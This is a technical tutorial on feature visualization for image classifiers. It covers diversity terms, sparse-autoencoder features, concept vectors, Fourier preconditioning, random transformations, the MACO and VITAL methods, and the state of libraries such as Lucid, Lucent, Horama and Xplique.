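Suppose a layer has two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and an image activates fur at 2 in one place and eyes at 1 in another. Its Gram matrix has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Swapping the two places leaves the matrix unchanged, so the similarity is 1 and the term doesn't reward the swap. Deleting the eye lowers the similarity only to 0.97, while deleting the fur lowers it to 0.24, because squaring gives more weight to the stronger channel. The term therefore rewards differences in texture and content, mainly in the most active channels, but not differences in layout.

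$C$ does not depend on whether a difference between images matters to the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that pushing images to differ can add unrelated things, such as eyes, and make the images differ in unnatural ways. For the ball channel, one might want a football in one image and a tennis ball in another, but $C$ doesn't separate them cleanly.

An element's absence from an image is therefore more informative than its presence. If an image without eyes still activates the channel strongly, the channel doesn't need eyes. But when eyes appear in only one image out of four, the diversity term may have added them. To find out whether the channel responds to them, a researcher needs the activation of each image, and should also remove the eyes and measure again.

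### Starting from photographs

Repeating the search from different noise may not produce different images. Erhan and colleagues mostly got the same image from nine random starts, although their networks were very small.

Photographs can supply the variety instead. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) looked for different "styles" within a single class. According to *Feature Visualization*, they recorded activations over the whole training set, grouped them into clusters and optimized an image for each cluster, with the cluster's centre as the target.

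Nguyen and colleagues (2016) searched for the same target from different starting images. For each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class, they recorded 4,096 activations from a late layer. They reduced each photograph's activations to a point on a plane and grouped the points into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre and started a search from each blurry average. Averages of 15 worked better than single photographs or averages of 50 or more.

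For "grocery store", the results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", the method produced separate red, yellow and green peppers, where earlier methods tended to mix the colours. For units inside the network, the method used the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that activated the unit most.

The images are easier to read, but some of what they show comes from the photographs, because a search that starts from a blurry shopfront may keep the shopfront whether or not it is needed to activate the unit. The researchers also set the number of images at ten, so the method returns ten whether a unit has two facets or fifty.

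Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this approach had limited success. They granted that dataset-based methods can separate facets more naturally, but such methods may be less helpful for predicting what the network does with unfamiliar images. The diversity term needs no photographs, so it can reveal something the photographs lack. Using both methods seems sensible for an important unit.

### Single channels, random directions and SAE features

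No number of images will give channel 55 a simple description, so the alternative is to study a different unit. Layer 4a produces 512 numbers at each position, which we can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each channel is one axis of this space, and a direction $v$ is any weighted mix of channels. There is no obvious reason why the axes should be easier to describe than other directions.

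Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no distinction between individual high-level units and random mixtures of them, and suggested that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this by applying a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet, which replaces every axis with a mixture of the original axes without losing information. The number of human concepts that match an axis would stay about the same if most directions were interpretable, and would fall if the original axes were special.

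Single units turned out to be somewhat easier to interpret than other directions. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), compares the best single unit for a concept with the best mixture after rotation, and for most concepts the single unit matches better. The test covers only a fixed list of concepts, so it misses directions that respond to anything else. Using optimized images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than channels. Adding a "black and white" channel to a "mosaic" channel gave a black-and-white mosaic, but they wrote that they had almost no clue how to select meaningful directions.

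Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find features automatically. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on five early layers of GoogLeNet and printed the optimized image for each example feature beside that of the most similar neuron. One neuron in layer 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with stronger pressure towards sparsity. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve ones grew, which supports the suspicion. This result also means that the features a researcher can visualize depend on a training setting. Gorton presents these cases as examples and doesn't claim a general trend.

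Images from deeper layers are harder to interpret. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) visualized features from layers 4a to 4e, including some for animals that face left or right. The optimized images tended to be very abstract, and Bozoukov relied on photographs to interpret them. More often than not, the images and photographs were consistent.

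In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) went further and tested what the features do. Flovik trained an autoencoder on a late layer of ResNet-18, another image classifier, after fine-tuning the classifier on a small subset of ImageNet. The optimized image for one feature developed from noise into circles and then into objects with the texture of golf balls. Flovik also edited the classifier's weights to suppress chosen features. Suppressing the "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to near zero but barely affected other classes. Churches and old petrol pumps both activated a "tower" feature, but suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps and left churches largely unaffected, which would be hard to predict from an image of a tower.

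*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* used a classifier trained on images of living nerve cells from healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. The optimized images for the classifier's SAE features resembled known structures, such as mitochondria clustered around the nucleus. This is encouraging, but a resemblance that an expert notices afterwards is weaker evidence than Flovik's edits.

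The best evidence that people understand learned directions better than neurons comes from a study that used photographs rather than optimized images. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed participants nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new ones matched, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, participants were right 85.1 percent of the time with learned directions and 76.2 percent with neurons. For VGG16, an older network, the figures were 81.5 and 77.1 percent.

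They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, a simpler technique than a sparse autoencoder. For each neuron, they learned ten directions from its top 300 photographs and tested only the one that was strongest in the most photographs. The result shows that the mix of things a neuron responds to often contains a clearer pattern, but not that a typical learned direction is clearer than a typical neuron.

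Researchers often judge a vision SAE by how sparse its features are or how little its dictionary items overlap. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that these measures correlated neither with each other nor with a score based on how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a description. So an SAE can do well on the standard measures and still have features that people can't interpret.

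### Concept vectors

A researcher can also choose a concept first and then look for its direction. Researchers usually collect photographs with and without the concept, such as a car, and train a simple linear classifier, or probe, to separate the two sets by their activations. The probe's weights form the concept vector. This direction is named after the chosen concept, but people seldom check whether it represents that concept.

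Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did check, using 148 concepts in ResNet50. They maximized

$$\frac{h(x)\cdot v}{\|h(x)\|},$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's full list of activations. Dividing by its length means that an image can't win just by making every activation larger. The image for "car" also contained vegetation and stretches of road.

To see how much such background contributes, the researchers collected photographs that the first probe had misclassified as containing the concept, and trained a second probe with these as its positive examples, so the second "car" probe had no cars among its positives. Across the 148 concepts, these second probes were still right 74 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The vectors from the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. When the researchers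 subtracted the shared part from the "car" vector, the road and vegetation became much fainter in its optimized image.

This is one of the better uses of feature visualization, because the image showed signs of a problem that the probe's accuracy did not reveal. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues admit that synthetic images can be hard to interpret, but here they only needed the image to suggest a problem that they could test for in other ways.

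### Choosing units without picking the attractive ones

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they hand-picked the random directions in their figure for interpretability. The figure therefore shows that some random directions are interpretable, but not how common they are. Their evidence for channels is much better because they published images for all of them.

That is impractical for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, so a researcher needs a rule for choosing units, fixed before anyone looks at the images. The simplest rule is to draw units at random, as Colin and colleagues did in 2024 with 80 neurons from the layers of VGG16. If half of 80 randomly drawn units are clear, the true share of clear units is probably between 39 and 61 percent. This estimate is rough but far more informative than a gallery.

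A random draw includes many units that hardly affect the network's output. To find SAE features that matter to the decision, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, drew one random photograph from each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction, after excluding any active on more than 10 percent of image patches. This gave 500 to 1,300 different features for each of six networks. Their pilot study showed that testing more features does more to stabilize the estimate for a whole network than testing each feature more often.

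A feeling of understanding is a poor basis for deciding which units to drop. Participants in the 2026 study saw an optimized image, nine photographs and heatmaps for each feature. They were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, at 3.68 on a five-point scale. Yet they did worst on DINOv2 when they had to click where a feature would be active in a new photograph, and their descriptions of its features agreed least.

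Many SAE features are dead, meaning that they almost never activate, so researchers also need to decide in advance whether to include them. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder with 34 million features, only 12 million of which were alive. If researchers discard the dead features, the share of clear features applies only to the rest, and they should also report how many they discarded.

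## Producing the image by optimization

After choosing a unit, a researcher can produce the image with a short loop of code. This requires a trained network, software that can compute gradients, and a starting image, normally faint random noise around mid-grey.

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run the image through the network as far as the unit and record the activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the image. The software works backwards from the unit to the pixels, one layer at a time.
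4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of steps, or when the activation reaches a chosen level.

In symbols, the fourth step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\nabla s(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ is the step size, which people find by trial and error. If raising one pixel's red value by 0.001 would raise the activation by 0.002, the gradient for that value is 2. With a step size of 0.01, the red value goes up by 0.02. All 150,528 values of a GoogLeNet input change at once in this way.

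### Why the plain loop produces noise

This loop raises the activation, but the picture is usually useless. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine, garish static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that carefully tuning the step size does not help. A long search tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the static still dominates.

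Part of the cause is the way these networks shrink an image. GoogLeNet's first filters are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time (a stride of two), so pixels along a row alternate between falling under the filter at four positions and at three. In two dimensions, the counts are 16, 12 and 9. If all the filter's weights were equal and every position mattered equally, the gradient would be almost twice as large at some pixels as at their diagonal neighbours. The gradient therefore contains a checkerboard whatever the unit responds to, and every optimization step adds some of it to the image.

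Pooling has a similar effect. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back only to that value. By layer 4a, GoogLeNet has halved the width of its grid four times, from 224 to 14, and each halving can add a pattern at its own spacing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought strides and pooling were an important part of the explanation, but said they did not fully understand why the noise forms.

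The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to change a network's answer. If the same loop starts from a photograph of a school bus and increases the "ostrich" activation, it can produce an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels an ostrich. Nguyen and colleagues call the images that start from noise "rubbish" examples and reserve "adversarial" for those that start from a photograph. In both cases, many tiny changes add up. Nobody would notice if each of the 150,528 values changed by 0.01. But if the average gradient is 0.01 in size and each change is in the direction that raises the activation, together they raise it by about 15, as long as the response stays roughly linear.

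### What a penalty on fine detail does

The obvious remedy is to penalize fine detail. Suppose that an image has only two parts, a smooth part of strength $a$ and a fine-grained part of strength $b$, and that the unit computes $a + 3b$. To stop the image from growing without limit, subtract a penalty on its size and maximize

$$a + 3b - \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2).$$

The slope is $1 - a$ in one direction and $3 - b$ in the other, so the best image is $(a, b) = (1, 3)$, which is mostly fine grain. Now penalize the fine part 25 times as much:

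$$a + 3b - \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + 25b^2).$$

The best image becomes $(1, 0.12)$. It is about eight parts smooth to one part fine, and it would look much cleaner.

It is a better picture of the unit if the 3 is a by-product of strides and pooling, because the penalty has then removed a distraction. But if the unit really detects fine detail, such as the weave of a fabric, the penalty has produced a picture of something the unit responds to less strongly. The calculation is the same in both cases, and we can't tell from the finished image which one applies.

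Penalties used in practice work on the same principle. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another method blurs the image slightly at every step, which in effect penalizes finer detail more heavily. Both methods also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this problem a little because it smooths the image but mostly preserves sharp edges.

### Changing the path of the search

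Mordvintsev found that reducing fine detail in the gradient, instead of in the image, greatly improved the pictures. Olah then reinterpreted this as optimizing the same objective in different coordinates, which mathematicians call preconditioning.

In the two-part example, suppose the program stores a number $v$ and sets $b = v/5$. The objective is still $a + 3b - \frac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, and the best image is still $(1, 3)$. But the slope with respect to $v$ is a fifth of the slope with respect to $b$, and each change in $v$ changes $b$ by a fifth as much, so the fine part moves 25 times more slowly. Starting from a blank image with a step size of 0.1, the search goes as follows.

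| | $a$ | $b$ | Activation $a + 3b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates, 20 steps | 0.88 | 2.64 | 8.78 |
| Rescaled coordinates, 20 steps | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.57 |
| Rescaled coordinates, 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 2.95 | 9.84 |
| Best image with the 25-fold penalty | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.36 |

After 20 steps, the rescaled search produces an image much like the penalized one, but after 1,000 steps, nearly all the fine grain has returned. Unlike a penalty, rescaling doesn't change the image the search eventually reaches, only the path to it, so the result depends on when the search stops.

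For real images, the coordinates come from the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the picture once to fine ones that alternate every pixel or two. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so broad waves are strong and fine ones weak. The program stores one set of numbers per wave, multiplies each by the strength typical of photographs, and converts the result back to pixels before running the network. Equal changes to the stored numbers then alter a wave with 50 cycles across the image a fiftieth as much as a wave with one cycle. Waves suit this purpose because the strengths of different waves are uncorrelated in photographs, while neighbouring pixels are correlated in much the same way all over the picture.

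Red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together, because a brighter patch has more of all three. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and used them to define new colour coordinates, a method called colour decorrelation. If there were only two colours, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, a gradient step in the new coordinates would change overall brightness 19 times as fast as the contrast between the colours. The search can still reach a vivid red-green pattern, but only if the gradient keeps pointing towards one.

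The choice of optimizer also affects the image. Most people use Adam, which adjusts the step for each stored number according to the recent size of its gradients. Adam's first step changes every number by the same amount, up or down. If the numbers are pixels, this exaggerates the faintest noise in the gradient, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show that such steps increase high frequencies. In scaled Fourier coordinates, the same rule changes the broad waves most.

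All of these coordinates allow the same images, with the same activations, but they can change which of a deep network's many local maxima the search reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether preconditioning has this effect or only speeds up the search. With the ordinary search, the images kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it is just very slow. On the other hand, preconditioning reduced the noise even with every other constraint switched off.

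A tutorial for the code library Lucid offers a little evidence that decorrelated Fourier coordinates do more than restrict the search. For channel 2 of layer 4a, 512 optimization steps reached an activation of 809 on raw pixels and 1,191 in the Fourier coordinates. A method that only restricted the search would be unlikely to do 47 percent better. But this is one run per setting, and both runs used random transformations, which put fine patterns at a disadvantage.

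### Moving the image at every step

Those transformations are the other main ingredient. Before each pass through the network, the program shifts, scales and rotates the image by small random amounts, and it carries the gradient back through these changes to the original. Over many steps, the search favours images that score well on average:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[s(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. Unlike preconditioning, this does change the objective.

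Random shifts, known as jitter, suppress fine patterns because those patterns depend on exact alignment. If stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, a one-pixel shift swaps light and dark, so averaging the original with the shifted copy gives flat grey. The same averaging leaves a wave 32 pixels long with 99.5 percent of its amplitude. Jitter also moves the image relative to the grid set by the network's strides, so a checkerboard that matches the grid at one optimization step no longer matches it at the next.

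Lucid's tutorial shows how much these transformations lower the activation. For channel 476 of layer 4a, the search reached 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with a jitter of two pixels, and 1,196 with strong shifts, scaling and rotation. The two-pixel jitter removed nearly a quarter of the activation, which suggests that the image made without transformations relied heavily on exact alignment. Researchers still prefer the image made with the strongest transformations, although it has only half the activation.

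Scaling and rotating the image during optimization has the same weakness as a penalty. A unit that responds only to stripes of an exact width or angle will score poorly on average across the scaled and rotated versions, and the search will favour a less specific image.

### The 2017 settings

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published the settings behind most of their images. They ran 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate (its step size) of 0.05, in Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colours. At each step they transformed the image in this order:

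1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

The first shift can be up to 16 pixels, the spacing of layer 4a's grid, so it covers every alignment with that grid.

Current libraries have different defaults. Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, pads the image by 12 pixels, shifts it by up to 8 pixels and then up to 4, scales it by 0.9 to 1.1, and rotates it by up to 10 degrees. Horama, a newer PyTorch library, runs 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1.0. At each step it takes six random crops, each about a fifth to a quarter as wide as the image, and adds noise. By default, it also scales down finer waves in the image, dividing by their frequency to the power 1.5. A wave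 with 50 cycles across the image therefore changes about 1/354 as much as a wave with one cycle, compared with 1/50 if the power were 1. Horama's documentation warns that this setting strongly affects the image.

Nguyen and colleagues note that networks of different depths often need different settings to give their best images. One network's images may therefore look clearer than another's because someone tuned the settings on the first. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, developed a tighter constraint, MACO, to extend the method to larger modern networks.

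### When the image comes out wrong

| What the image looks like | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine static or checkerboards | Search on raw pixels, without transformations | Use Fourier coordinates and add jitter |
| Flat grey, even after many steps | Gradient of zero, or no better image nearby | Start from stronger noise, or restore the transformations |
| Soft, with few edges | Too much blurring or smoothing | Weaken the penalty, or use preconditioning instead |
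| Strange colours | Correlated colours, or inputs in the wrong format | Decorrelate the colours; check the input range and colour order |
| Odd patterns along the border | Edge effects | Pad the image, then crop it |
| Pieces of an object scattered about | Adding another piece is easier than forming a whole | Start from a blurred average photograph, or favour changes near the centre |
| Still changing at the last step | Too few steps | Save the image at several points and run for longer |

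The most puzzling failure for a beginner is when the program runs normally but the image stays grey. Lucent's documentation shows this for channel 476 of layer 4a with the transformations switched off. It suggests that the search may be unable to find a better image near the starting point, and recommends increasing the standard deviation of the initial noise, which is only 0.01 by default.

A gradient of zero can have the same result. GoogLeNet uses an operation called a ReLU to turn negative sums into zero, so a unit whose sum is well below zero stays at zero when the image changes slightly. Lucid's tutorial avoids this at the chosen unit by maximizing the sum before the ReLU, but earlier layers can still block the gradient. For the first 16 steps, *visual*, another PyTorch library, lets through the parts of the gradient that would push negative sums up towards zero whenever a ReLU layer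 would otherwise block the whole gradient for an image. It doesn't alter the activations, so the unit's response to the final image is genuine.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) modifies the gradient much more extensively, instead of constraining the image. On ResNet50, the method takes just five steps on raw pixels. However, the search no longer follows the activation's true gradient, and the paper's argument that the modified gradient is faithful to the network depends on a hypothesis about how the network's internal features settle during training.

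Scattered pieces are harder to interpret. An image for "bell pepper" may contain many bits of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the network may have learned only the skin, which could be enough to classify a pepper, or that adding another patch of skin may be easier for the search than arranging one pepper. Starting from an average photograph produces a more coherent object but makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. A better test is to compare the network's responses to photographs of whole peppers and to the same photographs cut up and rearranged.

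Strange colours in an optimized image sometimes accurately reflect what the network learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on images whose colour channels were in the wrong order, blue-red-green instead of red-green-blue, to imitate a programming bug that accuracy scores might not reveal. The optimized images also had the wrong colours. Adjusting the colour settings to make them look right would have hidden the bug.

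### Software in 2026

Xplique, an explainability library built mainly for TensorFlow, has the clearest record of maintenance. piwheels' *Xplique* page lists three releases in February 2026. Xplique can optimize neurons, channels, layers and directions, and includes both Fourier preconditioning and MACO. *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, the package description for version 1.4.0 from 2024, lists feature visualization for TensorFlow models only and recommends TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier, though this may have changed in later releases. The combined-objective example in Xplique's feature visualization guide mistakenly passes only the first part of the objective to the optimizer, so anyone who copies it gets an image for one output alone.

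Horama is the more recent choice for PyTorch, but its developers call it a personal toolbox, and version 0.3.0 requires Python 3.7 to 3.10. They recommend Lucent to anyone who wants code faithful to the 2017 work. Lucent's last packaged release came out in May 2021, according to piwheels' *torch-lucent* page. Lucid is now mainly of historical interest. It does not support TensorFlow 2, according to the developers of Luna, a library inspired by Lucid. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists Lucid's repository as archived, with no changes since February 2023.

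Understanding the method doesn't require any of these libraries. Keras' *Visualizing what convnets learn* has a short working program that makes images for 64 filters of one layer, and *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* explains the loop in comments. To get readable images from deeper layers, one would then add the Fourier coordinates and the random transformations. Lucid's notebook on noise has code that compares these techniques on channel 452 of layer 4b. It starts with raw pixels, then tries smoothing penalties, transformations and the full combination, and saves the image after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps.

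## Keeping the image recognizable without inventing its content

The 2017 method of Fourier coordinates and random transformations works well on GoogLeNet, but on many larger networks it leaves noise and repeated fragments in the image. Constraining the image more tightly is the natural response, but a tight enough constraint makes any picture look realistic. A viewer then can't tell whether a dog appears because the unit responds to dogs or because the constraint makes dogs more likely.

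Such a constraint is called a prior because it expresses an assumption about what images look like before anyone runs the network. A prior usually lowers the activation an image reaches. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO, their 2023 method, one after another while making images for the class outputs of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The average class score rose from 5.1 with the full method to 11.7 without the random crops and added noise, while the images moved further from real photographs. But less natural images don't always score higher. The 2017 recipe's images were less natural than MACO's and scored only 3.2.

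The table runs roughly from the weakest prior to the strongest.

| Constraint | What it contributes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalties and random transformations | Smoothness | Noise and repeated fragments remain |
| Fixed strength for every wave (MACO) | A typical balance of coarse and fine detail | Patterns with an unusual balance can't appear |
| Generator network | Objects and scenes like those it trained on | The generator supplies the content |
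| Diffusion model steered by a text prompt | Realistic scenes that a prompt can specify | The prompt leaves out part of what the unit responds to |
| Matching chosen photographs (VITAL) | Colours, textures and parts from those photographs | The picture shows the photographs whatever the unit does |
| Dataset examples | The whole picture | The collection lacks the informative image, or the image contains irrelevant things |

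### Searching inside a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) produced the first very realistic images in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks*. They restricted the search to images that a generator network could produce. A generator turns a fairly short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. They trained theirs to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from 4,096 activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The training also rewarded the generator for images that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, a technique known as a generative adversarial network (GAN).

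The search then changes the code $h$ instead of the pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big[s(G(h)) - R(h)\big],$$

where $G(h)$ is the generated image and $R$ is a penalty that keeps the code within its usual range. CaffeNet's input has 154,587 values, about 38 times as many as the code. A change to one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the search can't easily build up static.

The abstract describes images that "look almost real", but they lacked variety and tended to resemble the nine photographs that activated the unit most. The same generator worked well for networks trained on other datasets, but only "somewhat well" for other architectures. This makes comparisons difficult, because the generator had learned to invert CaffeNet's activations and a poor image for a different network might come from the generator rather than the network.

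In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warned that a powerful prior may increase the risk of misleading images, because it is unclear whether a visual feature comes from the prior, the network or both. They had some evidence against this concern about the generator, since it could also produce blurry and cut-up images. When they searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", it even produced branches without birds, though a realistic picture might be expected to include one. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The edited photograph is much better evidence about the network than the generated images, because no generator was involved.

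### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues wanted to produce readable images from large networks without using a learned model of what images contain. Their method, MACO, uses the Fourier transform to represent an image as a sum of waves, as the 2017 recipe does. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall.

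Waves with the same magnitudes can form different patterns if their phases differ. For example, three waves along a line could have one, three and five cycles and magnitudes of 1, 1/3 and 1/5. If they all rise through zero at the same point, they add up to a fairly sharp edge between a dark area and a light one. If they all peak at the same point, they add up to a narrow bright band there and a narrow dark band half a cycle of the longest wave away.

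Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore takes the magnitudes from photographs and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and $r$ lists the average magnitude of each wave over a collection of photographs $D$, such as ImageNet. The term $r\,e^{i\varphi}$ combines each magnitude with a phase, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the waves back to pixels, and $\tau$ is a random transformation as before. The procedure has five steps:

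1. Compute $r$ once and keep it for every unit.
2. Start from random phases, which give a picture like soft, cloudy noise.
3. Convert the waves to pixels, take a random crop of about a quarter of the image, enlarge it, and add a little noise.
4. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and adjust only those.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, 256 times in the published settings. Average the pixel gradients from all the steps and use them as a transparency mask, which fades the areas that mattered least to the search.

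MACO helps in deep networks because the 2017 coordinates only slow the growth of fine waves, as in the two-part example in the last section. Fel and colleagues found something similar in a real vision transformer. They averaged the wave magnitudes of 2017-style images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more fine detail than in photographs. They had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and suggest that the slowing stops working when a network is too deep. MACO doesn't depend on this conjecture, because it prevents the search from strengthening the fine waves, however long the search runs.

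The paper also says the constraint ensures that the images "lie in the space of natural images". This is too strong, because the cloudy noise at the start has exactly the same magnitudes as the finished picture. The constraint also rules out some images that could be informative. If stripes of one width cover a whole image, nearly all its strength is in a few waves, so no choice of phases can produce it. MACO can at best gather the waves of about that width into one region. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative, for instance about spurious features (cues that merely tend to accompany a class).

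In a test of MACO, 174 people judged which of two partly covered versions of a photograph activated a unit more strongly. MACO images helped them, but 2017-style images did not help significantly more than no images. However, the units were all class outputs, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so anyone who recognized the class could do well without learning anything else about the network.

### VITAL: matching real images inside the network

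Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stopped maximizing the activation altogether. Their method looks for an image that produces the same distribution of activations inside the network as a set of real images does:

1. Choose about 50 reference images. For a class output, these are random training photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, cut the training photographs into patches and keep the ones that activate the unit most, with no more than one from each photograph.
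2. Run the references through the network. For every channel in four or five chosen layers, sort each image's activations from lowest to highest, then average the sorted lists.
3. Run the image under construction through the network and rank its activations in the same way.
4. Compute the squared difference between each activation and the reference value of the same rank, and average these differences.
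5. Change the pixels to reduce that average, with small penalties on roughness and extreme values. Shift the image slightly at each step.

Suppose a channel has four positions and the averaged reference list is 0, 1, 2, 7. An image with an activation of 7 at every position has an error of (49 + 36 + 25 + 0)/4 = 27.5, so the search removes extra copies of whatever the channel detects. This is how VITAL avoids the repeated fragments common in other methods. An image with activations of 2, 7, 0 and 1 has no error because order doesn't matter, so the method has little control over layout. Görgün and colleagues report poor results for complicated objects such as ambulances, and unrealistic structure in the image of a Persian cat.

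For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. This attribution method traces a unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the earlier activations. For example, photographs of birds often contain grass, which activates many channels. But the grass contributes little to a unit that detects beaks, so its relevance is low and the image doesn't have to include it.

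### What the VITAL tests measured

In one test, Görgün and colleagues measured how often images made for a class output were classified correctly, using both the network under study and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table gives the percentages for ResNet50 and for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. DeepInversion, an earlier method, uses statistics of internal activations but also optimizes the class score.

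| | ResNet50, own answer | ResNet50, CLIP's answer | ViT-L-16, own answer | ViT-L-16, CLIP's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-style | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

They also computed FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, where lower is better. On ResNet50, DeepInversion had the best score, 36, while VITAL scored 59 and MACO 361. For 90 units inside ResNet50, they compared each method's images with the 50 photographs that activated the unit most. The VITAL image activated the unit more strongly than the photograph in about 56 percent of comparisons, and the MACO image did so in 26 percent. MACO's low percentage is surprising for a method that maximizes activation. Its search uses only enlarged crops, while the tests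 use the whole image, which may explain part of the gap.

The class results are less impressive than they look, because VITAL starts from photographs of the right class. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognized VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs. The standard version for classes matches activations in earlier layers and does not use the class output's own weights, so replacing the weights of the "husky" output with random numbers would still produce the same picture of a husky.

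When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores for class outputs, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, concentrated on the cap. They describe a trade-off between how easily people can interpret an image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. They left the scores out of the main class experiments, so those images are easier to recognize but show less about what the network uses.

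They also contaminated the references with 5, 10 or 20 photographs from other classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 percent to 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 percent respectively, while the network under study still named the right class more than 99 percent of the time. They reasonably take this as a sign of stability, but the drop in CLIP's accuracy also shows how far the visible content depends on the references.

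The user study had 58 volunteers and three parts:

- Participants saw ten class names and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected the name.
- For ten units inside the network, they saw real image patches that strongly activated the unit, and rated how well the VITAL and MACO images matched them.
- They described nine class images in their own words, without seeing the class name. Each person saw a mixture of VITAL, DeepInversion and MACO images. A language model then scored how close each description was to the true class.

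VITAL did best in all three parts. In the first two, it received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, the median similarity score of its descriptions was more than 0.2 higher, and the fifth percentile was close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

The third part is the most convincing because participants had no label to guide them, but it shows only that people can name the class. The second part is close to circular because VITAL builds its image to match a unit's most activating patches, and participants then judged how well the image matched such patches.

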